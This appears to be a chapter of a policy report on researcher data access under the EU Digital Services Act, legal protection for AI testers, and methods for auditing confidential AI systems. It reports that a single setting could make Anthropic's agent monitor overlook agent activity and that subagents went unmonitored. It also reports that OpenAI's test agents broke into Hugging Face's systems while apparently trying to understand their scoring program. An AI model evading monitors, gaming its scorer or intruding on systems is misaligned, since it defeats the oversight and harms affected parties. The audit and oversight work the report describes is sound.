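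A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides do not reach an agreement. The platform can also go to court. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, a platform that believes the researcher is not entitled to any data may need to challenge the reasoned request itself within a short time limit in Ireland.

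**Delivery.** The coordinator decides whether the platform sends the data to the researchers or lets them work in a secure data room. The platform must supply documentation such as codebooks and may not restrict the researchers' choice of analytical software.

The slowest permitted path, without extensions or lawsuits, looks like this:

| Stage | Maximum time |
|---|---|
| Coordinator's decision | 80 working days, or 16 weeks |
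| Platform's objection and the coordinator's reply | 30 days, or about 4 weeks |
| Request for mediation | 5 working days, or 1 week |
| Appointment of a mediator | 20 working days, or 4 weeks |
| Mediation | 40 working days, or 8 weeks |

That adds up to about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months. A team that applied on the day a parliament called a snap election would get its data long after the vote. The coordinator can also take more than 80 working days if it gives reasons and a new date, and the delegated act doesn't limit how long the extension can be.

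The procedure favours the platform in one respect. The platform can object, ask for mediation and appeal, while a researcher whose application fails receives the reasons but cannot start mediation. The researcher can apply again or go to court, but few university departments have money for a lawsuit.

### The first year of applications

Before the route opened, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed prospective applicants. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next* reports that 103 of them planned a total of 602 applications in the first 12 months. If these had arrived at a steady rate, coordinators would have received about 330 by 19 May 2026. They received 49, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had approved none, according to Bruns's record of Weller's talk.

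Some of the shortfall may reflect optimism among survey respondents, who could state a plan without committing to it. But the experience of one well-prepared team suggests that the procedure itself discourages people.

In *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi describe applying for TikTok data with a colleague on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The three researchers, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks, and two of the three had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Ireland rejected the application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven criteria.

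In its application, the team had not justified the data and period it requested, or shown that it could keep the data secure. It also failed to prove that its members were university researchers, because the documents were not in English or Irish. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose view would not have bound Ireland either way.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for writing something like a grant proposal when the regulator needed a legal file that could survive a court challenge from TikTok. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is good advice for a large university, but it means an applicant's success may depend on the strength of its administration as well as its science.

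Ireland is also a bottleneck. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services when the survey came out, because many technology companies have their EU headquarters there. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their own country's coordinator, which then does the first assessment, though Ireland must still do the final one.

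The strictness is justifiable because these applicants want some of the most sensitive data that platforms hold, and one leak could discredit the whole scheme. Still, after almost eleven months without an approval, nobody knew whether platforms would deliver usable data when a coordinator ordered them to.

### Public data and the fine on X

The public route has a longer record, and platforms have treated applicants very differently. X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters, according to a separate set of Bruns's conference notes. Approval rates do not measure the quality of the data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were both breaching their duties on researcher access, bringing the number of platforms with such findings to four, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds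 TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that platforms also decide which account types, older records and other details count as public, so researchers may receive less than an ordinary user can see.

The Commission's December 2025 decision against X is the clearest statement of what the public route requires. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses a copy of the decision that a US House committee published. About €40 million of the €120 million fine was for obstructing researchers.

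For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees assessed them, all part-time. X would ask an applicant for more information on one point and then reject the application on another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply but gave applicants two weeks. Rejected applicants could buy comparable access for $5,000 a month or more, which made X's concern about the sensitivity of the data hard to believe.

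The decision also settled several arguments about the law, at least as the Commission reads it:

- Access to public data must be free.
- Applicants do not need to belong to an institution or live in the EU.
- Research on how people misuse a platform counts, as well as research on its design. It can include data from outside the EU where this helps to explain risks within it.
- A platform cannot use its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from scraping, which means collecting public pages with software.

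The legal right to scrape may matter most, because researchers who have it do not have to wait for approval. But the platform can still block the scraper, and the researcher then has to prove eligibility to that same platform. Marsh and Seiling note that researchers still have no clear way to challenge an unfounded refusal. Coimisiún na Meán cannot request public data on researchers' behalf.

The group Democracy Reporting International sued X in Berlin for access to public data about the German election of 23 February 2025, and won an interim order on 6 February. X contested the order, and the dispute was still unresolved when Germany voted. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the EU's courts have yet to clarify whether private parties can enforce the act by suing.

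Enforcement by the Commission was even slower, taking two years from opening the case against X to issuing the fine. X then had 90 working days to fix its treatment of researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Researchers who applied for access in 2023, including doctoral students, could have finished their projects before that deadline.

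### What Article 40 leaves out

Peers records that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The act's special duties generally apply four months after a designation, so researchers should soon be able to ask OpenAI how ChatGPT handles, for example, questions about voting or self-harm. The designation covers the service that the public uses, so it gives nobody a right to examine OpenAI's unreleased models or ChatGPT's models inside another company's product.

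Article 40 does not cover most other AI systems. A vendor of hiring software, for example, sells to employers and will never reach the threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's AI Act lets officials evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help, but outsiders have no right to start such an evaluation.

### Legal risk in the United States

American researchers have no federal equivalent of Article 40. Senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have created one, in 2022 and again in 2023, but neither version passed. Researchers can still test what they can reach without the platforms' help, but doing so may break the law.

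The main criminal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. For years it was unclear whether violating a website's terms of service broke this law. Most job sites forbid fake profiles, for example, but an auditor may need pairs of invented applicants who differ only in sex or race to test whether a site treats them equally.

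Christian Sandvig and other researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination sued the US government in 2016 over the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that violating a consumer website's terms of service is not, by itself, a crime under the act. He dismissed the case because the planned research was therefore legal. The ruling is useful to researchers, but it does not bind other courts, and the judge did not decide whether the Constitution protects this kind of testing.

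The Supreme Court took a similar view a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search had not exceeded his authorised access. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a written policy can lower the gate or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy is about finding security flaws, so it does not clearly cover testing an algorithm for discrimination. It also does not stop states from prosecuting or companies from suing.

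For most researchers, a civil lawsuit is the more realistic danger. In 2022, the data company hiQ persuaded a federal appeals court that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute. Later that year, a trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms of service, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Scraping can therefore be a breach of contract even when it does not violate the Act.

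X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the campaign group used scraped posts in a report on hate speech. A judge dismissed the suit in 2024, finding that X mainly wanted to punish the group for its criticism. A small research team facing the same suit might have given in long before that ruling.

### The safe harbour proposal

Researchers who test AI models usually need an account, and the terms they accept often forbid the tests they want to run, such as trying to get harmful answers. The company can sue them or close their accounts. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it would reproduce scenes from well-known films.

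Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support. They want AI companies to make two promises:

1. **A legal safe harbour.** The company will not sue over good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws.
2. **A technical safe harbour.** The company will not suspend accounts for such research. Because it may have trouble telling researchers from other users, it could let a trusted third party, such as a university, approve them in advance. At a minimum it should explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal.

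The same protection could also shelter bad actors. Someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to have been testing the safeguards.

This objection is weak against the legal promise, because a court or company can review afterwards what the person did: whether they reported the flaw, kept dangerous material private and stopped when they had enough evidence. Someone who sold the instructions would fail on every count and lose the protection. The objection is much stronger against the technical promise, because a company has to decide whether to close an account while the questions are still coming in, before it knows whether a report will follow. Approval in advance would help, but it would bring back a gatekeeper, and the first people approved would probably be those with university addresses and good connections.

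A sensible compromise would set stricter rules for more dangerous tests. Anyone could test a chatbot for political bias or racial stereotypes without registering, since the answers would be of little use to a criminal. Tests involving pathogens or cyberattacks would require advance approval from a body independent of the company, with a right of appeal.

Brundage and colleagues support "targeted" safe harbours that apply only to auditors who follow established good practice. They also warn against creating a liability gap, in which nobody has to pay for harm. If a tester carelessly publishes customers' private conversations, for example, the company's promise not to sue should not prevent those customers from suing.

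Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders who find certain ways around their models' safeguards, but some of these programmes have been open only by invitation or application. OpenAI has also required participants in its biosecurity programme to sign confidentiality agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue over it, and to relax conflicting terms of service. The standard makes these protections easier to offer, but each company can still decline to offer them or withdraw them later.

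A safe harbour protects researchers who test what they can already access, but it does not expand that access. This is enough for many black-box tests, but researchers who need a platform's viewing records or a model's activations also need a right of access.

### Making access dependable

An auditing body that wants outsiders to contribute would have to turn these scattered rights and promises into access that researchers can plan around. The foundation is a legal right to specified kinds of data, held by anyone who meets published conditions. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving auditors the evidence their question requires, and the same principle could apply to outsiders. The law should also protect scraping and test accounts, so that researchers can still collect data when the official channel fails and can check whether the data a company provides are genuine.

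Missed deadlines need a consequence. If a platform does not answer a request for public data within, say, 20 working days, the law could treat the request as approved, since anyone can already see the data. Automatic approval would be reckless for private messages or model weights, so a late decision on those could go straight to a more senior reviewer, with the delay made public.

An arbiter should make binding decisions in disputes over access to both public and non-public data, and researchers should be able to bring cases to it. The coordinator already does much of this for non-public data, but platforms effectively judge their own refusals to provide public data. If the auditing body also requests data from the same companies, a separate panel with technical and legal members would be a better arbiter.

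**Penalties** have to grow with delay. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and also periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with €10 billion a year in turnover, the highest fine would be €600 million, and the highest periodic penalty would be

$$0.05 \times \frac{€10\text{ billion}}{365} \approx €1.4 \text{ million a day}$$

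The fine is much larger, but a company may expect it to come years later, if at all. The daily penalty gives the company a reason to hand over the data promptly, but only if the penalty starts soon after the arbiter's decision rather than after a separate two-year investigation.

Finally, researchers need help with costs. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that researchers need data to win grants, but need funding to get through the application for data. This is hardest for early-career researchers and those at poorer institutions. GESIS has begun advising applicants. An auditing body could go further by employing lawyers and data protection specialists to help any qualified applicant for free, and by providing a secure workspace already approved by regulators. Each team would still have to justify its research question, but it would not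 have to design its own security system. The money could come from the same levy on companies that pays for audits, provided that the companies have no say in which researchers receive help.

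## Inspecting confidential systems without exposing them

A right of access does not settle how a company can show its systems to outsiders without losing what it has good reason to keep confidential. Four kinds of material need protection, and they differ in size and in how long they stay dangerous:

- The weights of the most capable models can fill several terabytes. Anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely and remove its safeguards.
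- Personal data, such as job applications and chatbot conversations, concern people who never agreed to an audit.
- Trade secrets, such as a training method, may be short enough for a visitor to memorise.
- Security details, such as a flaw in a monitoring system, may be just as short, but they lose most of their value to an attacker once the company fixes the flaw.

The size of a secret determines which safeguards can protect it. If a company let auditors take out only one megabyte of data a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take a million days, but the same limit would not protect a secret that fits in a paragraph.

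Auditors also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to pass the test, and a government's questions about weapons may be classified.

Three methods protect these secrets in different ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the auditee must trust | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the auditee's premises | The auditors | A report, and whatever the auditors remember | The auditors | The auditee, to show them the real systems |
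| Secure computing environment | The system or its data, and the auditor's code | Approved results | The hardware maker and whoever checks the results | The hardware maker, and the auditee to supply the real system and data |
| Cryptographic proof | The auditor's test inputs | The system's answers, with proofs | The proof software | The proof software, and the auditee to give users the same model |

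### Inspectors who work inside

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently at the largest banks. These inspectors work for the government, so the companies cannot choose them or send them away.

Even so, an inspector who works on site may not understand the system. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold in the coolant. Resident inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not recognised how serious it was.

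Inspectors can also grow too close to the organizations they inspect. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it supervised banks. He reported that its staff were too deferential, and one employee told him of seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* applies the resident model to AI developers. Outsiders would work in the developer's offices, with nearly the same access as its staff. The developer can protect large secrets by giving the outsiders company laptops, logging what they open and forbidding them to take copies away. Courts and regulators already use such controls. In US patent cases, for example, experts may read an opponent's source code only on a secured computer at a law office, and someone logs every session.

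These controls protect weights and customer records better than they protect training methods, which an evaluator can remember. To protect those methods, the developer depends on confidentiality agreements and on waiting periods before an evaluator can join a competitor. The developer already faces a similar risk from its own engineers, who know more and can often join a competitor without a waiting period.

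The evaluator METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found that changing a single setting could make the system mislabel an agent's activity and probably overlook it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester also found that the system was not monitoring subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

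A remote tester could have missed both problems because they were in the infrastructure around the model. The pilot is good evidence that embedded assessments can find faults, but it could not show how many remained because one person examined only part of one system.

### Terms for access, duration and escalation

An embedded evaluator depends heavily on the agreement that grants it access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends settling the main terms before work begins.

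Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do similar work. The developer would grant requests for further access by default and explain any refusal. Interviews with staff matter because they can reveal that people do not follow a written procedure. But staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to a channel the evaluators cannot see.

The assessment could last for a fixed period, continue until the evaluators finish an agreed set of tests, or have no end date. A fixed period is easiest to plan, but evaluators may discover something important on the last day. The paper favours a continuous presence because developers change their internal models and tools so often that findings quickly go out of date. Evaluators would also already be in place, with contracts signed, when an incident happens.

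However, a permanent presence makes capture more likely. To counter this, the paper suggests rotating evaluators between reviews or asking colleagues who do not work at the developer to check the findings.

Serious findings would go first to a named senior employee responsible for safety. If that person did not deal with them adequately, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The paper leaves escalation to a government body as a high-priority extension, partly because developers may refuse to host evaluators who can report them to the authorities.

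The biggest difference from the nuclear model is in enforcement. A reactor's resident inspector reports to an agency that can shut the reactor down, but an embedded evaluator whose last resort is the developer's board must rely on the directors to put safety ahead of the company's interests. METR's pilot had even less recourse, since its public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a fault.

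### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues note that California's reporting law did not apply, because it covers only narrowly defined critical incidents. OpenAI nevertheless invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate the agents' behaviour, and theirs was the only outside investigation.

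Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days during July and August, with seven questions agreed in advance. The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits after the researchers found gaps in early versions of their report. The researchers also asked for a fuller set of transcripts than they had first received.

The researchers had too many transcripts to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They could not query the main model or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They concluded that one of the agents' main motivations was to understand the program that scored their work.

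The arrangement protected OpenAI's secrets thoroughly. The researchers worked on its premises within an agreed scope, and OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from the report. These terms were probably too protective, because they also limited what the public could learn about an incident that had harmed another company. But being on site let the researchers ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were reading, which is hard to learn from the data alone.

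### The commitments that followed and the Accenture arrangement

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised employee-like access.

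Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, a very large sum in a field where a leading evaluator had at most 50 staff at the start of the year.

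Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. An unwelcome finding could therefore lose Accenture much more business than an evaluation contract. Even if Anthropic never threatened that business, Accenture's managers would know what it was worth, and a harsh report could also make Claude harder to sell to their clients.

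The arrangement appears to conflict with standards that evaluators published the same day. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that an embedded evaluator have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. It also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after unflattering findings.

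Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, saying that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would consider pooled or government funding better. Accenture would still have its consulting business to protect under either kind of funding.

Replacing Accenture with a non-profit would not remove every tie. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the Forum's members share funders with one another and exchange staff with the industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he writes that the Forum's AEF-1 standard overlooks recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it cannot stop evaluators from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

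These ties give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that evaluators have been. METR published faults in Anthropic's monitoring, which is some evidence against capture, although Anthropic had already fixed at least one of them. A sensible response would be to embed several organisations with different sources of funding. For example, Accenture could supply staff and engineering, while an organisation that does no business with Anthropic chose the tests and wrote the conclusions. In its letter, the Forum also asks developers to embed several organisations and leave them free to say where they disagree, though it mentions their expertise and viewpoints, not their funding.

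### Approved code in a secure environment

An auditor who only needs the result of a calculation may not have to see confidential material. For example, researchers who use OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on medical records, write their programs using dummy data. The programs then run on the real records inside the data centres that already hold them, and trained staff check the results before release. OpenSAFELY also publishes a log of the code that researchers run. In 2020, researchers used it to study the factors linked to Covid-19 deaths among 17 million adults in England without receiving copies of the records.

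In a hiring audit, the auditor could send a program to run where the vendor stores its applicant records. The program would calculate selection rates for each job and output only those rates. Someone other than the vendor should approve the program, because the vendor could otherwise reject any analysis that might embarrass it.

Results can still reveal secrets when someone combines them. If an auditor learns that a tool recommended 99 of 412 applicants, then excludes applicants over 65 and gets 98 of 411, the auditor knows that the tool recommended the one applicant over 65. The environment can block results about very small groups, but a determined person may find a combination that it doesn't block.

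A more systematic defence, called differential privacy, adds random noise to each count. In a common version, the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how much one person's record can affect the result. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the noise is about 14 people. In the earlier sample of 1,675 applicants per group, this would shift a selection rate by about 0.8 percentage points. In a group of 100 it would shift the rate by 14 points, far more than the 6-point gap that the auditor wants to measure. Strong privacy is therefore cheap for a large employer's audit and can ruin a small one's. Repeated queries also use up the protection, so the environment has to limit them.

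For AI models, the secure environment can be part of the chip. "Confidential computing" keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory while the program runs, so even the machine's operator should be unable to read them. The chip also computes a cryptographic hash of the loaded software and signs it with a secret key. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets an auditor check remotely that the expected code and model are running.

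The same method can protect both the developer and the auditor. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's summary of a technical meeting, describes a design from the non-profit OpenMined that lets an auditor test a model without receiving it or showing the developer the questions. A government could use this design to test a model for knowledge of weapons without revealing its own knowledge of them.

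Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested language models of up to 70 billion parameters on Nvidia chips and found that confidential computing generally slowed typical queries by less than 7%. Confidential computing is harder to use with the largest frontier models, because their weights must be spread over many chips. The *AViD Workshop 2026* summary says current versions are typically impractical for them.

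A more serious weakness for audits is that the auditee may own the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which reads signals between a processor and its memory using equipment that costs less than $1,000. They extracted secret keys from secure Intel and AMD processors and could then forge attestations. Chip makers generally do not promise protection against someone with physical access, which a dishonest developer who owns the machine would have. An auditing body could avoid the problem by running the environment in a data centre that neither side controls, or by using sealed enclosures that record tampering.

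Attestation also does not show whether the auditee supplied its material honestly. A vendor that deleted embarrassing applications before the audit would still get a genuine attestation for a calculation on doctored records.

### Proving which model gave the answers

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. It relies on a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing one number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find another file with the same one. The developer calculates

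$$C = H(W, r)$$

where $H$ is the formula, $W$ is the model's weights and $r$ is a secret random number that prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights. An audit could then proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes the fingerprint $C$ before it sees any test.
2. The auditor chooses an input $x$, such as an applicant's details, and sends it.
3. The developer runs the model and returns the answer $y$, along with a "zero-knowledge proof". The proof establishes that the developer has weights that match $C$ and that these weights produce $y$ from $x$. It reveals nothing else about the weights.
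4. The auditor runs a checking program on $C$, $x$, $y$ and the proof. If the developer used other weights or another input, the check fails, except with negligible probability.
5. The auditor repeats this for every test input, calculates the result, such as an impact ratio, and reports it for the model with fingerprint $C$.

This solves the problem of falsified answers, which Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors could not detect from predictions alone. An auditor with a valid proof could rely on the answers without seeing any hidden layers.

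Proofs can also cover training. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built ZkAudit, in which a developer publishes fingerprints of its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for a calculation on the secret data, such as a search for copyrighted works. The researchers tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems. It keeps the weights and data secret but reveals the model's architecture.

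Users may still get a different model from the one audited. Suppose a vendor has model A, with an impact ratio of 0.95, and model B, with a ratio of 0.60. It publishes A's fingerprint, answers every test with A and passes, then installs B for its customers. Every proof was valid, but none covers the tool that screens real applicants. This can also happen without dishonesty, because a routine update changes the fingerprint and the audit then describes an old version.

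The vendor could close the gap by attaching a proof to every answer it gives a customer, but proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proofs for 3,350 test applicants would take about 35 days on one machine. An auditor could wait or use more machines, but a chatbot's users could not wait 15 minutes for each reply. In 2025 another system, zkGPT, took less than 25 seconds to prove a run of GPT-2, which is about a hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter model.

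A model with a terabyte of weights is nearly 40 times larger than the 13-billion-parameter model, if both store them in the usual 16-bit format. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports rapid progress over the past two years and calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible "in coming years". For now, these proofs suit simple hiring tools much better, because many of those tools are tiny compared with a language model.

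A cheaper way to close the gap is to check only some answers. The company records what users asked and what they received, and a trusted party reruns a random sample on the audited model. If a fraction $q$ of the answers came from another model, and the rerun always exposes a substitution, the chance that $k$ checks catch at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

If auditors check a sample of 300 answers, they have a 95% chance of catching a company that uses a different model for 1% of its answers. The chance falls to about 3% if the company swaps the model for only one small customer who receives 0.01% of the answers. The sample should therefore include enough answers from each customer.

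Rerunning a model is technically difficult because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same input. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Researchers at the AViD workshop presented a prototype that deals with this problem. Rerunning also requires complete records and someone the developer trusts with the weights.

Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that signs each output in a way that ties it to particular weights, but until such signatures are routine, someone has to inspect the servers. An evaluator already embedded at the developer could, at unannounced times, calculate the fingerprint of the model customers are using and publish only whether it matches.

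## What auditors conclude, what is published and what follows

The public can learn from a matching fingerprint which model an evaluator examined, but not whether the model is acceptable. To judge that, the evaluator needs a criterion, which can come from the company's own claims or a standard set by someone else.

### Claims and outside standards

Suppose a vendor advertises an impact ratio of at least 0.90 for every job, and an auditor measures 0.85 for one of them. The claim is false, but the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule. A second vendor claims only 0.70 and the auditor measures 0.75, so the claim is true, but the tool fails the rule. An auditor who checked only claims would give the second tool a better report than the first, even though only the first satisfies the rule.

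A company can also pass any check of its claims by claiming less, as developers can under the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify what a company says and also to evaluate its systems and practices against its safety policies, the law and industry best practice. This evaluation is harder for the most capable models, because auditors have few settled outside standards to apply.

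In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that writing more fixed standards is the wrong response because AI changes too quickly. In under a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to read and create images, so a standard written for the first version would have missed much of what the later version could do. People also find new uses for a model. In early 2023, the program AutoGPT began chaining instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans, which no earlier internal audit had tested for. Risk can also rise while the model stays the same, for instance if better biological design software makes the model's programming skills useful to a terrorist.

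Manheim and colleagues call the creation of fixed standards "actively harmful" because many bodies produce inconsistent ones that nobody follows. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board, modeled partly on the boards that write accounting standards, to keep revising the methods auditors use. The board would have auditors examine the whole development process, including training data and the company's safety culture, and would give people harmed by AI a say alongside those who benefit.

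Accounting also shows that a standing board can give in to political pressure. In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US rules, proposed that companies count stock options paid to staff as an expense. Technology companies objected, the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution against the plan, and the board settled for requiring companies to disclose the cost. It required them to count the options as an expense only in 2004, after Enron and other scandals. A fixed rule is harder to weaken through lobbying than one a board can keep revising.

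Manheim and colleagues argue mostly by analogy and do not show that standing boards produce better audits. Their case is strong for dangerous capabilities, where last year's test may be useless, and weaker for hiring tools, where auditors still use a ratio from 1978. Constantly revising the criteria also makes it hard to see whether a system has improved. To limit this problem, a board could number each edition of its criteria and have auditors report results under both the old and new editions for a year.

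### How sure the auditor is

Financial auditors tell readers how much work supports a conclusion. For "reasonable assurance", they test records, confirm balances with banks and others, and examine the company's controls. They then give an opinion that the accounts are fairly presented, with a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. For "limited assurance", they mostly question managers and look for implausible figures, then conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts were materially wrong. Auditors of US listed companies do the fuller work on annual accounts and the lighter work on quarterly ones.

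Brundage and colleagues adapt this idea in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The dates below are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, usually for a few weeks, with black-box access and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and company practices, for months, with grey-box access and staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
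| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does, over several years, with white-box access | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, continuously, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented an evasion that the designers had not thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

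An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. AAL-3 auditors could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, because they would have an account of all the company's computing. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

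The two upper levels were not feasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote, and the dates they gave for those levels assumed that large investments would start soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year.

The audits available today can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably miss a determined fraud. Readers could easily overlook that, or mistake the assurance level for a safety grade, even though an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Reports should therefore show the assurance level alongside a list of what the auditor took on trust.

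### When a finding expires

Auditors often examine a version of a system that is about to change. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly run tests to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Testing an earlier configuration helps somewhat, but it cannot establish that the last change worked.

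Even small updates add up. Suppose each update to a hiring tool has a 3% chance of changing its impact ratio enough to matter. After a year of monthly updates, the chance that none has done so is

$$0.97^{12} \approx 0.69$$

With weekly updates it is only about 0.21, so an annual audit would be out of date for most of the year.

A finding can also expire while the software stays the same, for example because an employer starts recruiting in a different city. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the auditor record the version, the permitted uses, the people affected, the input data and anything left out of the review. If one of these changes, someone has to reassess the finding. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They would review things that change slowly, such as governance, periodically, re-examine a system after a major release or incident,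 and use software to monitor for changes between reviews.

Under a strict version of this rule, a vendor might delay a security fix to keep its audit valid. The auditor and the vendor could agree beforehand which changes would invalidate the audit, such as a new model or cut-off score. For smaller changes, the auditor could rerun a short standard test.

### When the evidence is insufficient

A financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence can "disclaim" an opinion, which means declining to say whether the accounts are right. Algorithm auditors need the same option. In the earlier example, with 1,675 applicants in each group, the 95% range for the impact ratio was 0.72 to 0.90, so the system could either pass or fail the four-fifths rule. An auditor forced to choose would be tempted to pick the answer its client preferred.

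METR reached a conclusion of this kind about part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, before automating it completely.

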